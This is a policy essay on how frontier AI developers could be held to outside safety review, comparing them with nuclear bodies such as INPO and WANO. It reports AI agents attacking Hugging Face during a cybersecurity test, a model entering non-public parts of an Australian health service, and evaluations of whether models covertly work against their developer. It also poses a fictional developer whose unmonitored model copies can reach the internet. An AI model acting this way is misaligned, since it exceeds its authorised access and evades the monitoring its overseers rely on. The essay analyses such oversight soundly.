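Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no equivalent of INPO. Outside reviewers test their models, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let some of these reviewers work inside their companies. But each developer chooses most of its reviewers and negotiates what they may see and publish. Governments can punish a developer in several ways, though rarely for ignoring a reviewer.

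### Comparing notes

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry association. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives it three tasks: identifying good practice, advancing research and helping companies, governments and academics share information. Inspecting members is not one of them. In a separate brief, the Forum says the field is still at an early stage of building ways to share information about risks and incidents, and suggests learning from aviation and nuclear power. WANO has shared such information for decades, but TEPCO still set aside WANO's reports on the Blayais flood.

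OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a peer review in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, using difficult simulated situations, and published the results. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, models that reason at length before answering generally resisted prompts meant to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic argued that companies should compare notes because no single team can think of every useful test, and nuclear plants benefit from reviewers from other plants for the same reason.

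However, the two companies tested each other's models and did not inspect each other's work. A WANO team would have watched the staff and asked who responds to an alarm. The results were public, so a bad one could embarrass a company more than a confidential WANO report would. But neither company could make the other fix a fault or take part again.

### Tests by nonprofits and governments

Most outside review has taken place shortly before a model's release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's use of independent testers on early versions of models to GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined areas such as deception, cyber attacks and the planning of laboratory work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the nearly finished model is not enough, because a model can do damage inside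 the company long before its release and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, a safety research group, sells evaluations, so it has an interest in deeper access, but events at OpenAI in July 2026 support its argument.

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried something more like a corporate peer review. Participating developers showed it their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then published a general report. WANO, by contrast, normally shares its general lessons only with its members.

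The US and British governments also test models, with the developers' agreement, through the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats developers' partnerships with CAISI as a building block of future regulation. US Executive Order 14409 set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). These findings go straight to a government, whereas INPO's usually do not. But CAISI is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release.

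### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two employees of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate. METR published their report in August.

The investigators had two days on site at first. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three investigators came every day, they spent 18 person-days on site. A routine review of Russia's floating nuclear plant took thirteen experts two working weeks, or about 130 person-days.

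The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Records left by a large group of AI agents are harder to check than an odd observation at a nuclear plant, where a reviewer can ask the operator who was on shift. Greenblatt thought the field lacked good ways of overseeing agents that work together.

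METR's report on OpenAI improved on nuclear practice by being public. Anyone could read it within about six weeks of the attack, whereas outsiders have never seen WANO's reviews of Fukushima Daiichi. But OpenAI decided how long the investigators stayed, and METR had no right to return to check whether the problems had been fixed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control.

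Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the two companies then sought considerable control over publication, partly because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

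One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies the way INPO compares plants.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consultancy. It argues that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Yet it pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. INPO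 is also funded by its members, but no single utility can switch to another reviewer.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Their terms differ widely:

| Assessor | Task | Time and access | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI and the public, in two reports |
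| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, and the quality of its monitoring | Records and versions of the model from that run | OpenAI, with publication terms still to be tested |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site | OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

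Transluce set out its six-week plan in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), gives the details of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so, which is valuable when they can't see the evidence themselves.

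The limits on conversation are more worrying. OpenAI approves a list of staff whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reproduces an NPR report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet people not on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The outsiders who exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom had been sitting with the shifts, and they might have missed the problem if they had been allowed to meet only approved operators.

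Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. The secrecy of nuclear reviews would not help employees who fear their own employer.

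Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. That seems right. The programme is also a pilot, and WANO took 17 years to make reviews mandatory for its members.

Even with full access, an evaluator may change little. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the work might have little effect if companies gave the findings little weight when deciding what to train or release. The published terms deal mostly with access and disclosure, and no developer has publicly agreed to stop a training run because an embedded evaluator objects. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That could give the reviewer some leverage, since a company that knows the publication date has a reason to fix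 the problems by then.

### Who could make a developer act

The European Commission has the strongest regular powers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

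California's main frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Ignoring an evaluator's advice does not break the law unless the developer also commits a violation such as breaching its own framework or misleading the public.

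Invented figures can illustrate how differently these penalties might work. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of 40 billion would lose 500 million by delaying a model to fix a fault, and 50 million through public disapproval if it released the model unfixed. A single Californian penalty of 1 million would not change its decision, even if it were certain to pay. The largest EU fine would be 1.2 billion, which would justify the delay if the company saw more than a 37.5% chance of paying it. If losing the European market for a year would cost 8 billion, a chance of about 5.6% would be enough, so the power to stop the business matters more than the fine, as it does with reactors.

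California can do more than impose small penalties on AI developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The courts have not yet tested his claims. If he wins, other developers will have more reason to correct weaknesses that evaluators document, but they may also become less willing to let evaluators document them.

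Illinois has made outside audits of AI developers compulsory from 2028. This should stop a company from declining a review. It would help less when a company accepts an auditor's advice and then neglects it, unless the state is prepared to judge whether the repair was good enough. The European Commission faces the same difficulty with its nuclear reviews.

The White House has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, appoint an internal team to check the controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

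The board committee is the accord's most useful part. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the committee receives the outside evaluator's reports and must see that the company deals with the problems. An AI evaluator could therefore reach the directors from the start, which INPO did not do at Peach Bottom, provided that executives do not filter the report. But the government does not appoint an auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

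The government has also shown that it can act abruptly. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). An American developer therefore faces something like a shutdown order, but it cannot easily predict when the order will come or whether acting on an evaluator's findings would help to avoid it. This unpredictability could make AI companies as wary of admitting a danger as TEPCO's managers were.

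On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. Its report is due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027.

### A FINRA for AI

Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency at the centre of the main American proposal for giving AI review legal force. The SEC supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Every brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA examines its more than 3,000 members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

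In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026), Mark Thomas, then a law student, proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into such a body. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A company that released it anyway could face fines, suspension of the model or, in an extreme case, a ban on operating. These penalties would make S in the inequality very large and tie it directly to the review.

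Google published its own version of the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC. Under Google's proposal, companies would submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. The White House was reviewing the Bessent plan in July, but in September it chose the voluntary accord.

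Thomas filled in many of the details that these plans left out:

- Membership would at first cover any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the supervising agency could change the threshold.
- Independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
- A charge on companies that supply computing power would pay for the body, so that it did not depend on any one developer.
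- The body itself would handle examinations and lighter penalties, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring. The supervising agency would deal with major violations, and could write a rule itself if the body failed to.

He had also dropped his April suggestion that each developer have its own board seat, except perhaps at first, because elected representatives would make it harder for one firm to tilt the rules in its favour.

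Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept the basic approach but see several dangers in it. They compare industry funding with the way companies paid the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. They would therefore fund standard-setting only from neutral sources and let developers pay for shared testing equipment. They would also require companies to guarantee access to their models for several years, because companies now grant it one release at a time. A body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. The science of testing such models is also unsettled, so Nguyen and colleagues would for now certify a company's processes, much as WANO looks at how an operator manages its plant.

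The objection about measurement is harder to answer than the one about money. FINRA's examiners can check a broker's records against a rule. An AI examiner who thinks a model might deceive its developer may have only a few odd test results, and a company facing a costly suspension will dispute them. Thomas expects a process aimed at settlement to resolve most disputes, with formal rulings in rare cases.

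Banning a member would also be much harder for an AI body than for FINRA, which can expel one broker among thousands without disturbing the market. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, some of them very powerful. He would counter their power with independent directors, whistleblower protection and a supervisor willing to intervene. Even with these safeguards, smaller penalties, such as a delayed release, would be more credible than a ban.

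*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the main role to government. It proposes a regulator that sets binding standards and can intervene in an emergency, subject to quick court review. Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give an agency the salaries, funding and speed it would need, but has never done so. His practical argument is fairly persuasive, but it does not settle whether staff would be candid with an examiner who can also punish their company. INPO avoids part of this problem by leaving punishment to others. Thomas would separate technical staff from enforcement staff, but that may not reassure an engineer whose notes could reach both.

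### What AI review has of INPO's supports

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), written before most of these arrangements existed, compares the AI industry with aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary safety bodies can play an important part because they draw on the companies' own expertise and money. The paper takes four lessons from each industry and makes seven recommendations, five for industry consortia and two for national regulators. It studies two industries in which such bodies have been key to better safety, so it is better evidence of what voluntary review can achieve than of how often it succeeds. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes for lessons on protecting AI, raises the possibility that competitive pressure may make self-regulation inadequate.

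James Ellis, INPO's former head, listed five reasons for its success in his slides: engaged chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, support from the industry, accountability and independence. Under accountability, Ellis included grades, follow-up, peer pressure and insurance rates. AI review has these supports only in part:

| INPO's support | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
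| A power that can stop the business | Export controls, used without a settled procedure | The Commission can order a model off the market | The internet regulator can stop a public service |
| A route from the reviewer to that power | Some published findings and government tests | Incident reports and experts the Commission appoints | The state's own assessments |
| Access to directors | Promised in the voluntary accord | No general right for outside reviewers | None publicly known |
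| Comparable grades from inside reviews | None | None | None publicly known |
| Mutual insurance or shared liability | None among developers | None among developers | None publicly known |
| Inspection by peers | Model tests in 2025 | None of its own | None publicly known |

American developers have the most outside reviewers and are beginning to give them a route to the board. They lack a regulator that regularly learns of serious findings and can act on them by a known procedure. They also have less reason than utilities to want a strict reviewer. An accident at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them, but the others would not have to help pay for it, as utilities do under the Price-Anderson Act, and they could gain customers if a rival were delayed. Thomas sees rivalry as an advantage, because each company would want the examiners to be hard on the others. That may help once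 membership is compulsory, but until then a company can respond to a strict examiner by choosing another.

The EU has the better regulatory backstop, but most of the developers it would need to examine train their models far away, in the United States or China. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe and still use it internally, although it would lose European customers. The Commission can find faults without a peer body, but its staff could learn more from one than from a company's own paperwork.

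In China, the state reviews AI services. Companies must often pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering generative AI to the public, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. These rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would largely not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside the developer.

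## How a global AI review body could gain leverage without a world government

Suppose ten AI companies from several countries set up a global review body modelled on WANO, and it sends a team to one member, a fictional frontier developer called Tarn. The team finds that Tarn runs thousands of copies of its newest model on internal work but monitors only about two-thirds of them, and that some of the unmonitored copies can reach the internet. Tarn would have to halt its main training run for three months to close the gap, and it refuses. Its home state, which wants Tarn to stay ahead of foreign rivals, points out that the company has broken no law and takes no action.

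Tarn can have the same costs as the company in the earlier example of AI fines, where the repair cost 500 million and disapproval cost 50 million. Under C < R + pS, an outside penalty has to add more than 450 million in expected cost before Tarn will make the repair. Five designs might produce such a penalty:

| Design | Who applies the penalty | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Licences tied to a review | Regulators in countries where Tarn sells | Tarn |
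| Certified jurisdictions | States that import AI products | Every developer in Tarn's home state |
| Chip conditions | States that host the chip suppliers | The home state's developers, when they next need chips |
| Liability pool | Insurers and fellow members | Tarn, through its premium |
| Disclosure | Customers, investors, courts and other governments | Tarn |

### Licences tied to a review

A country could pass a law requiring developers to have a licence to offer their most capable models there, and make a satisfactory report from the review body one of the conditions for getting it. The review body would only have to report, because the regulator would impose any penalties.

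*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a national regime that could include this condition. A developer would notify its government before a large training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval to start, as companies do for rocket launches. The regulator would carry out a second check before release and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model.

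Tarn's home state won't use either check, which leaves the release checks of other countries. If one mid-sized country is worth 400 million a year to Tarn, its regulator can't force the repair alone, because even the certain loss of that market plus 50 million from disapproval would cost Tarn less than the repair. Five such countries acting together would put 2 billion at stake, and Tarn would make the repair if it saw more than a 22.5% chance of losing them all. But the countries would have to commit before Tarn decides. If each waits to see what the others do, Tarn can expect most of them to keep buying.

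The regulators would also need grounds for refusal that would survive an appeal. If Tarn challenged a refusal in court, the regulator might have to produce evidence that Tarn's staff had given the reviewers in confidence, and staff would be more guarded at the next review. Reviewers might also hesitate to give an unsatisfactory rating if it could shut a company out of a market. And because the fault in this case lies in how Tarn uses the model internally, Tarn could leave all five markets and carry on with its training run.

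### Certifying the home state

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose certifying jurisdictions. Other states would refuse AI products from countries without a certificate. The certifier would check whether Tarn's home state has a law and a regulator able to act on a serious finding. It has neither, so it would lose its certificate or never get one.

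This would also shut out other developers in the same country whose monitoring may be good. That is unfair, but it gives them a strong reason to press their government to deal with Tarn. Suppose the country's developers together earn 12 billion a year in the participating states, and the government values the lead it gets from leaving Tarn alone at 3 billion. The government should act if it sees more than a 25% chance that those states will close their markets.

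The main weakness of the design is that they might not carry out the threat. The existing EU members could keep Bulgaria waiting for membership with little harm to themselves, but a country that stopped its firms from using a leading AI model would suffer immediately. The threat is more believable if customers can switch to a certified rival that is nearly as good, although Tarn's government would then call the scheme protectionism. Importers would also have to trace where a model came from, which is hard if a company in a certified country has built Tarn's model into its own product.

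*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns of two common failures in certification: the certificate may not reflect what happens in practice, and the programme may not achieve its goals. Tarn's home state could pass the required law and set up a regulator, but never give it enough staff to challenge a large developer. Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety while its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A certifier would therefore have to look at cases in which the regulator had overruled a company, but a new regulator wouldn't have any.

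### Conditions on the supply of chips

Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run their largest models. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. The agreement would develop in stages:

- Every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
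- The registry records who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
- Manufacturers build security features into the chips themselves.
- Suppliers make access to chips depend on the agency's safeguards.

Auditors could also look for secret training runs in large data centres. Under one proposal Belfield describes, they would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with an unreported training run. The auditors would learn nothing about the content of the work.

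The industry's concentration makes this more practical than it sounds. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The penalty could also be very large. If a shortage of new chips delayed Tarn's next model by a year at a cost of 10 billion, a 4.5% chance of losing the supply would be enough to justify the repair. But the chips Tarn already owns would keep working, so its current training run could continue.

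The design works best against a country that has no chip industry and wants to buy American chips. It works badly against the United States and China, where it matters most. If Tarn is American, the United States would have to withhold chips from a company it has already decided to leave alone. If Tarn is Chinese, the United States is already withholding its best chips. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that there were few Chinese orders for it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened the limits, including on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

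These limits are meant to keep China behind, and a Chinese developer can't escape them by fixing a safety fault. To use chips as leverage over safety, Washington would have to offer to relax some of the limits in return for safety fixes. President Trump has instead said he would accept selling China no chips at all, though he acknowledged that China would then make its own (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). An offer to relax the limits would give Washington less leverage as China's own chips improve.

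A group of supplier countries could in principle set the conditions together. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The declaration covers items that would give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. Its published terms don't make supply depend on a safety review. The signatories also don't include Taiwan, home to the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, or the Netherlands, home to the leading maker of the machines that print them.

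Belfield's plan also assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models. He says the case for the plan would be much weaker if that stopped being true, or if developers found much more efficient methods or ways to spread training over many smaller sites.

### A shared liability pool

The Price-Anderson Act made American utilities share the cost of a large nuclear accident. A post in the newsletter aashishreddy describes another part of the system that could suit AI. American Nuclear Insurers, a syndicate of insurance companies, sent its own engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. The post suggests that AI insurers could examine a developer as a whole, including its monitoring and internal governance, so their inspections would include the fault at Tarn.

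Suppose that the ten developers agree to share the damages from any major accident equally, and that Tarn's fault adds a 3% chance of a 20 billion accident over the next year. Each developer would owe 2 billion if it happened, so the fault adds 60 million to each one's expected costs. The repair is worth 110 million to Tarn, including the disapproval it would avoid, but Tarn still refuses to make it. The other nine together expect to lose 540 million. They would do better to pay for the whole repair than to leave the fault alone, but Tarn could then hope for the same help next time.

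Charging Tarn for the risk it creates would be better. A premium of 3% of 20 billion is 600 million, enough to change Tarn's decision. But if the insurers put the added risk at only 1%, the premium falls to 200 million and Tarn leaves the fault alone. The premium works only if the insurers estimate the risk at more than 2.25%, and nobody has the accident records to tell 1% from 3%. The aashishreddy post argues more generally that reactors changed slowly and left records of past incidents, whereas AI models change fast and have no known base rate for catastrophes.

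It may also be difficult to prove that a model caused the damage. If someone uses Tarn's model as one of several steps in making a biological weapon, Tarn will deny that its model made the difference. An accident could also cost more than all ten developers can pay. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger they get. A government would have to cover the rest, probably the home state that has just refused to act.

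*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) suggests rewarding developers that obtain a certificate from a federal body by capping the damages they would owe after an accident. That might attract developers who would resist a penalty. It would do nothing about Tarn if the company's home state gave the certificate too easily or protected it from lawsuits altogether.

If joining a worldwide pool were voluntary, the riskiest companies would have the best reason to stay out, because they would have to pay the most. The pool therefore needs some authority to make membership compulsory. Countries where Tarn sells could require membership as a condition of a licence, but, as before, they would find it hard to stay united.

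### Telling governments or the public

The review body could also reserve the right to disclose a serious finding if the company has not corrected it by a fixed date. Members would agree to this when they joined. Tarn might have 60 days to start the repair. If it didn't, the body would tell the home government, then regulators in the countries where people use Tarn's models, and finally the public, in a summary that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

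This is the only one of the five designs that the body could largely operate by itself. Disclosure has no fixed penalty, but it makes penalties from foreign regulators and insurers more likely, because they would learn of the fault. INPO's president had to ask for his Peach Bottom letter to reach the NRC, whereas at Tarn the equivalent disclosure would be automatic.

The finding might also matter in court. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. They argue that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight for the same reason. A written warning from the review body, followed by Tarn's refusal, could be very damaging evidence after an accident.

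Disclosure could make staff less candid, but the fixed period for repairs reduces this problem because the body would not disclose a fault that the company fixed in time. The home state could still forbid the report's release on national security grounds. Tarn could also avoid disclosure by resigning from the body in the first 60 days, unless the membership agreement let the body disclose findings about former members.

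### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Most power companies do not compete across borders, so a French reviewer can take home a good idea from a Canadian plant without the Canadian company losing customers. But frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers around the world, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets. An engineer from a rival would learn things at Tarn that were worth far more than the review. The rival would also gain from a finding that delayed Tarn's next model, so Tarn could plausibly say that the finding was exaggerated.

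The usual proposal for protecting developers' secrets is to send outsiders such as METR and let the developers supply test methods and advice from a distance. This works fairly well, but it loses the practical knowledge that peer reviewers have from doing the same job themselves. Former employees of other developers could provide some of that knowledge if their contracts allowed it.

Copying is harder to deal with. A reactor stays where it is when the NRC shuts it, but a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can quickly be copied to another country. A thief, an employee or the developer itself could make a copy before a ban took effect, and if Tarn had published the weights, nobody could get them back. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels set out by RAND, a research organisation. That level would probably stop criminal gangs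 and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states.

Control over chips offers some protection even after a model's weights are stolen, because the thief could not easily serve millions of customers or run thousands of agents for months without a large data centre. It offers much less protection against a model that can do damage while running on modest equipment.

AI developers also replace models faster than utilities replace reactors, which last for decades. WANO reviews a station every four years. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a four-year cycle would cover one model in twelve. The review body would have to return before each large training run and each release, and whenever the company reported a serious incident. It could also receive monitoring data continuously, as WANO has begun to do with plant performance.

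But the company changes more slowly than its models. Tarn's monitoring gap could persist through several models, and a reviewer could check in an afternoon whether the company had closed it. Cihon and colleagues recommend a similar approach to certification, with lasting criteria for how an organisation governs its work and technical criteria that change with the technology.

In one respect AI is easier to oversee than nuclear power. Belfield thinks international governance could focus on five to ten of the largest companies, far fewer than WANO has to cover. A body with ten members could keep reviewers at each one all year. But losing two members would affect it much more than it would affect WANO, because if those two were leading AI developers, much of the danger might then be outside the body's oversight.

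### When a state protects its own company

The strongest objection to all five designs is that Tarn's home state may actively obstruct them. It could refuse visas to the reviewers, forbid Tarn to share information with foreigners, or threaten tariffs against countries that close their markets to Tarn. If each of five mid-sized countries expected to lose 1 billion from American or Chinese retaliation, it would need a very good reason to act over a fault that had not yet hurt anyone, and Tarn would know this. Retaliation can therefore bring p, the chance that Tarn ever incurs the penalty S, close to zero without changing the size of S.

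The United States and China are the most likely to do this, because they have most of the leading developers and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI.) iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that his administration relies on the companies' own promises, including one to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. KJZZ adds that he announced penalties for American companies that build data centres abroad. If he imposes them, foreign governments will have fewer of those companies' assets under their jurisdiction.

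China speaks more warmly of international cooperation. Its foreign ministry responded to the supply-chain declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to exclusive "small circles", etnet reports. The ministry was demanding inclusion, which is far from offering to let foreign reviewers into Chinese companies.

However, a government and its leading developer don't want quite the same things. The government wants Tarn to stay ahead, but it doesn't want Tarn's agents to enter the systems of its own hospitals or ministries. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached records about individual patients. A government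 that ignores foreign reviewers might listen if its own security agency confirmed their findings. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic earlier in 2026 suggests that Washington will restrict an American developer if it is alarmed enough.

People within a home state can also disagree with one another. Even if the American president wanted to leave Tarn alone, a state attorney general could sue it, its directors could overrule its chief executive, and its insurers could ask questions. Disclosure would help all of them. This reply is much weaker for China, where a critic of a developer has fewer public ways to oppose the central government's decision.

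Each of the two governments might also accept review of its own companies if the other did the same. Each would give up some secrecy and get a better view of its rival's safety problems. But the reviewer's findings would be valuable intelligence, and each side would suspect the other of showing only what it wanted to show. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, calls any kind of arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

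Given these replies, the objection is not decisive when a home state is indifferent, divided or poorly informed. But if American or Chinese leaders understand the fault and are determined to protect Tarn, none of the five designs is likely to force a repair.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the proposal left out chip export controls, the subject on which Washington has most to offer. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

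The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had adopted that term, but China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". The two governments may disagree more about what the dialogue should cover. EconoTimes reports that Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not list these as an area of work. Exchanging advice on such checks would help a future review body, though it would not give either country a right to see the other's results.

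By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

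Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the official Chinese news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The day after the meeting, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

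The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the United Daily News, which said Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round in September. They run the two countries' trade talks, and the preparations for the November round also went through the trade channel. That gives the dialogue access to people with real authority but also ties it to tariff disputes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disagreements over AI chips remained.

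None of these announcements would get Tarn's fault fixed. Tarn's unmonitored agents have not yet attacked anyone, so there is no incident to report. If they did attack a company in the other country, an alert could help show that the attack was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. That would be valuable, but it would not make a developer act on a warning.

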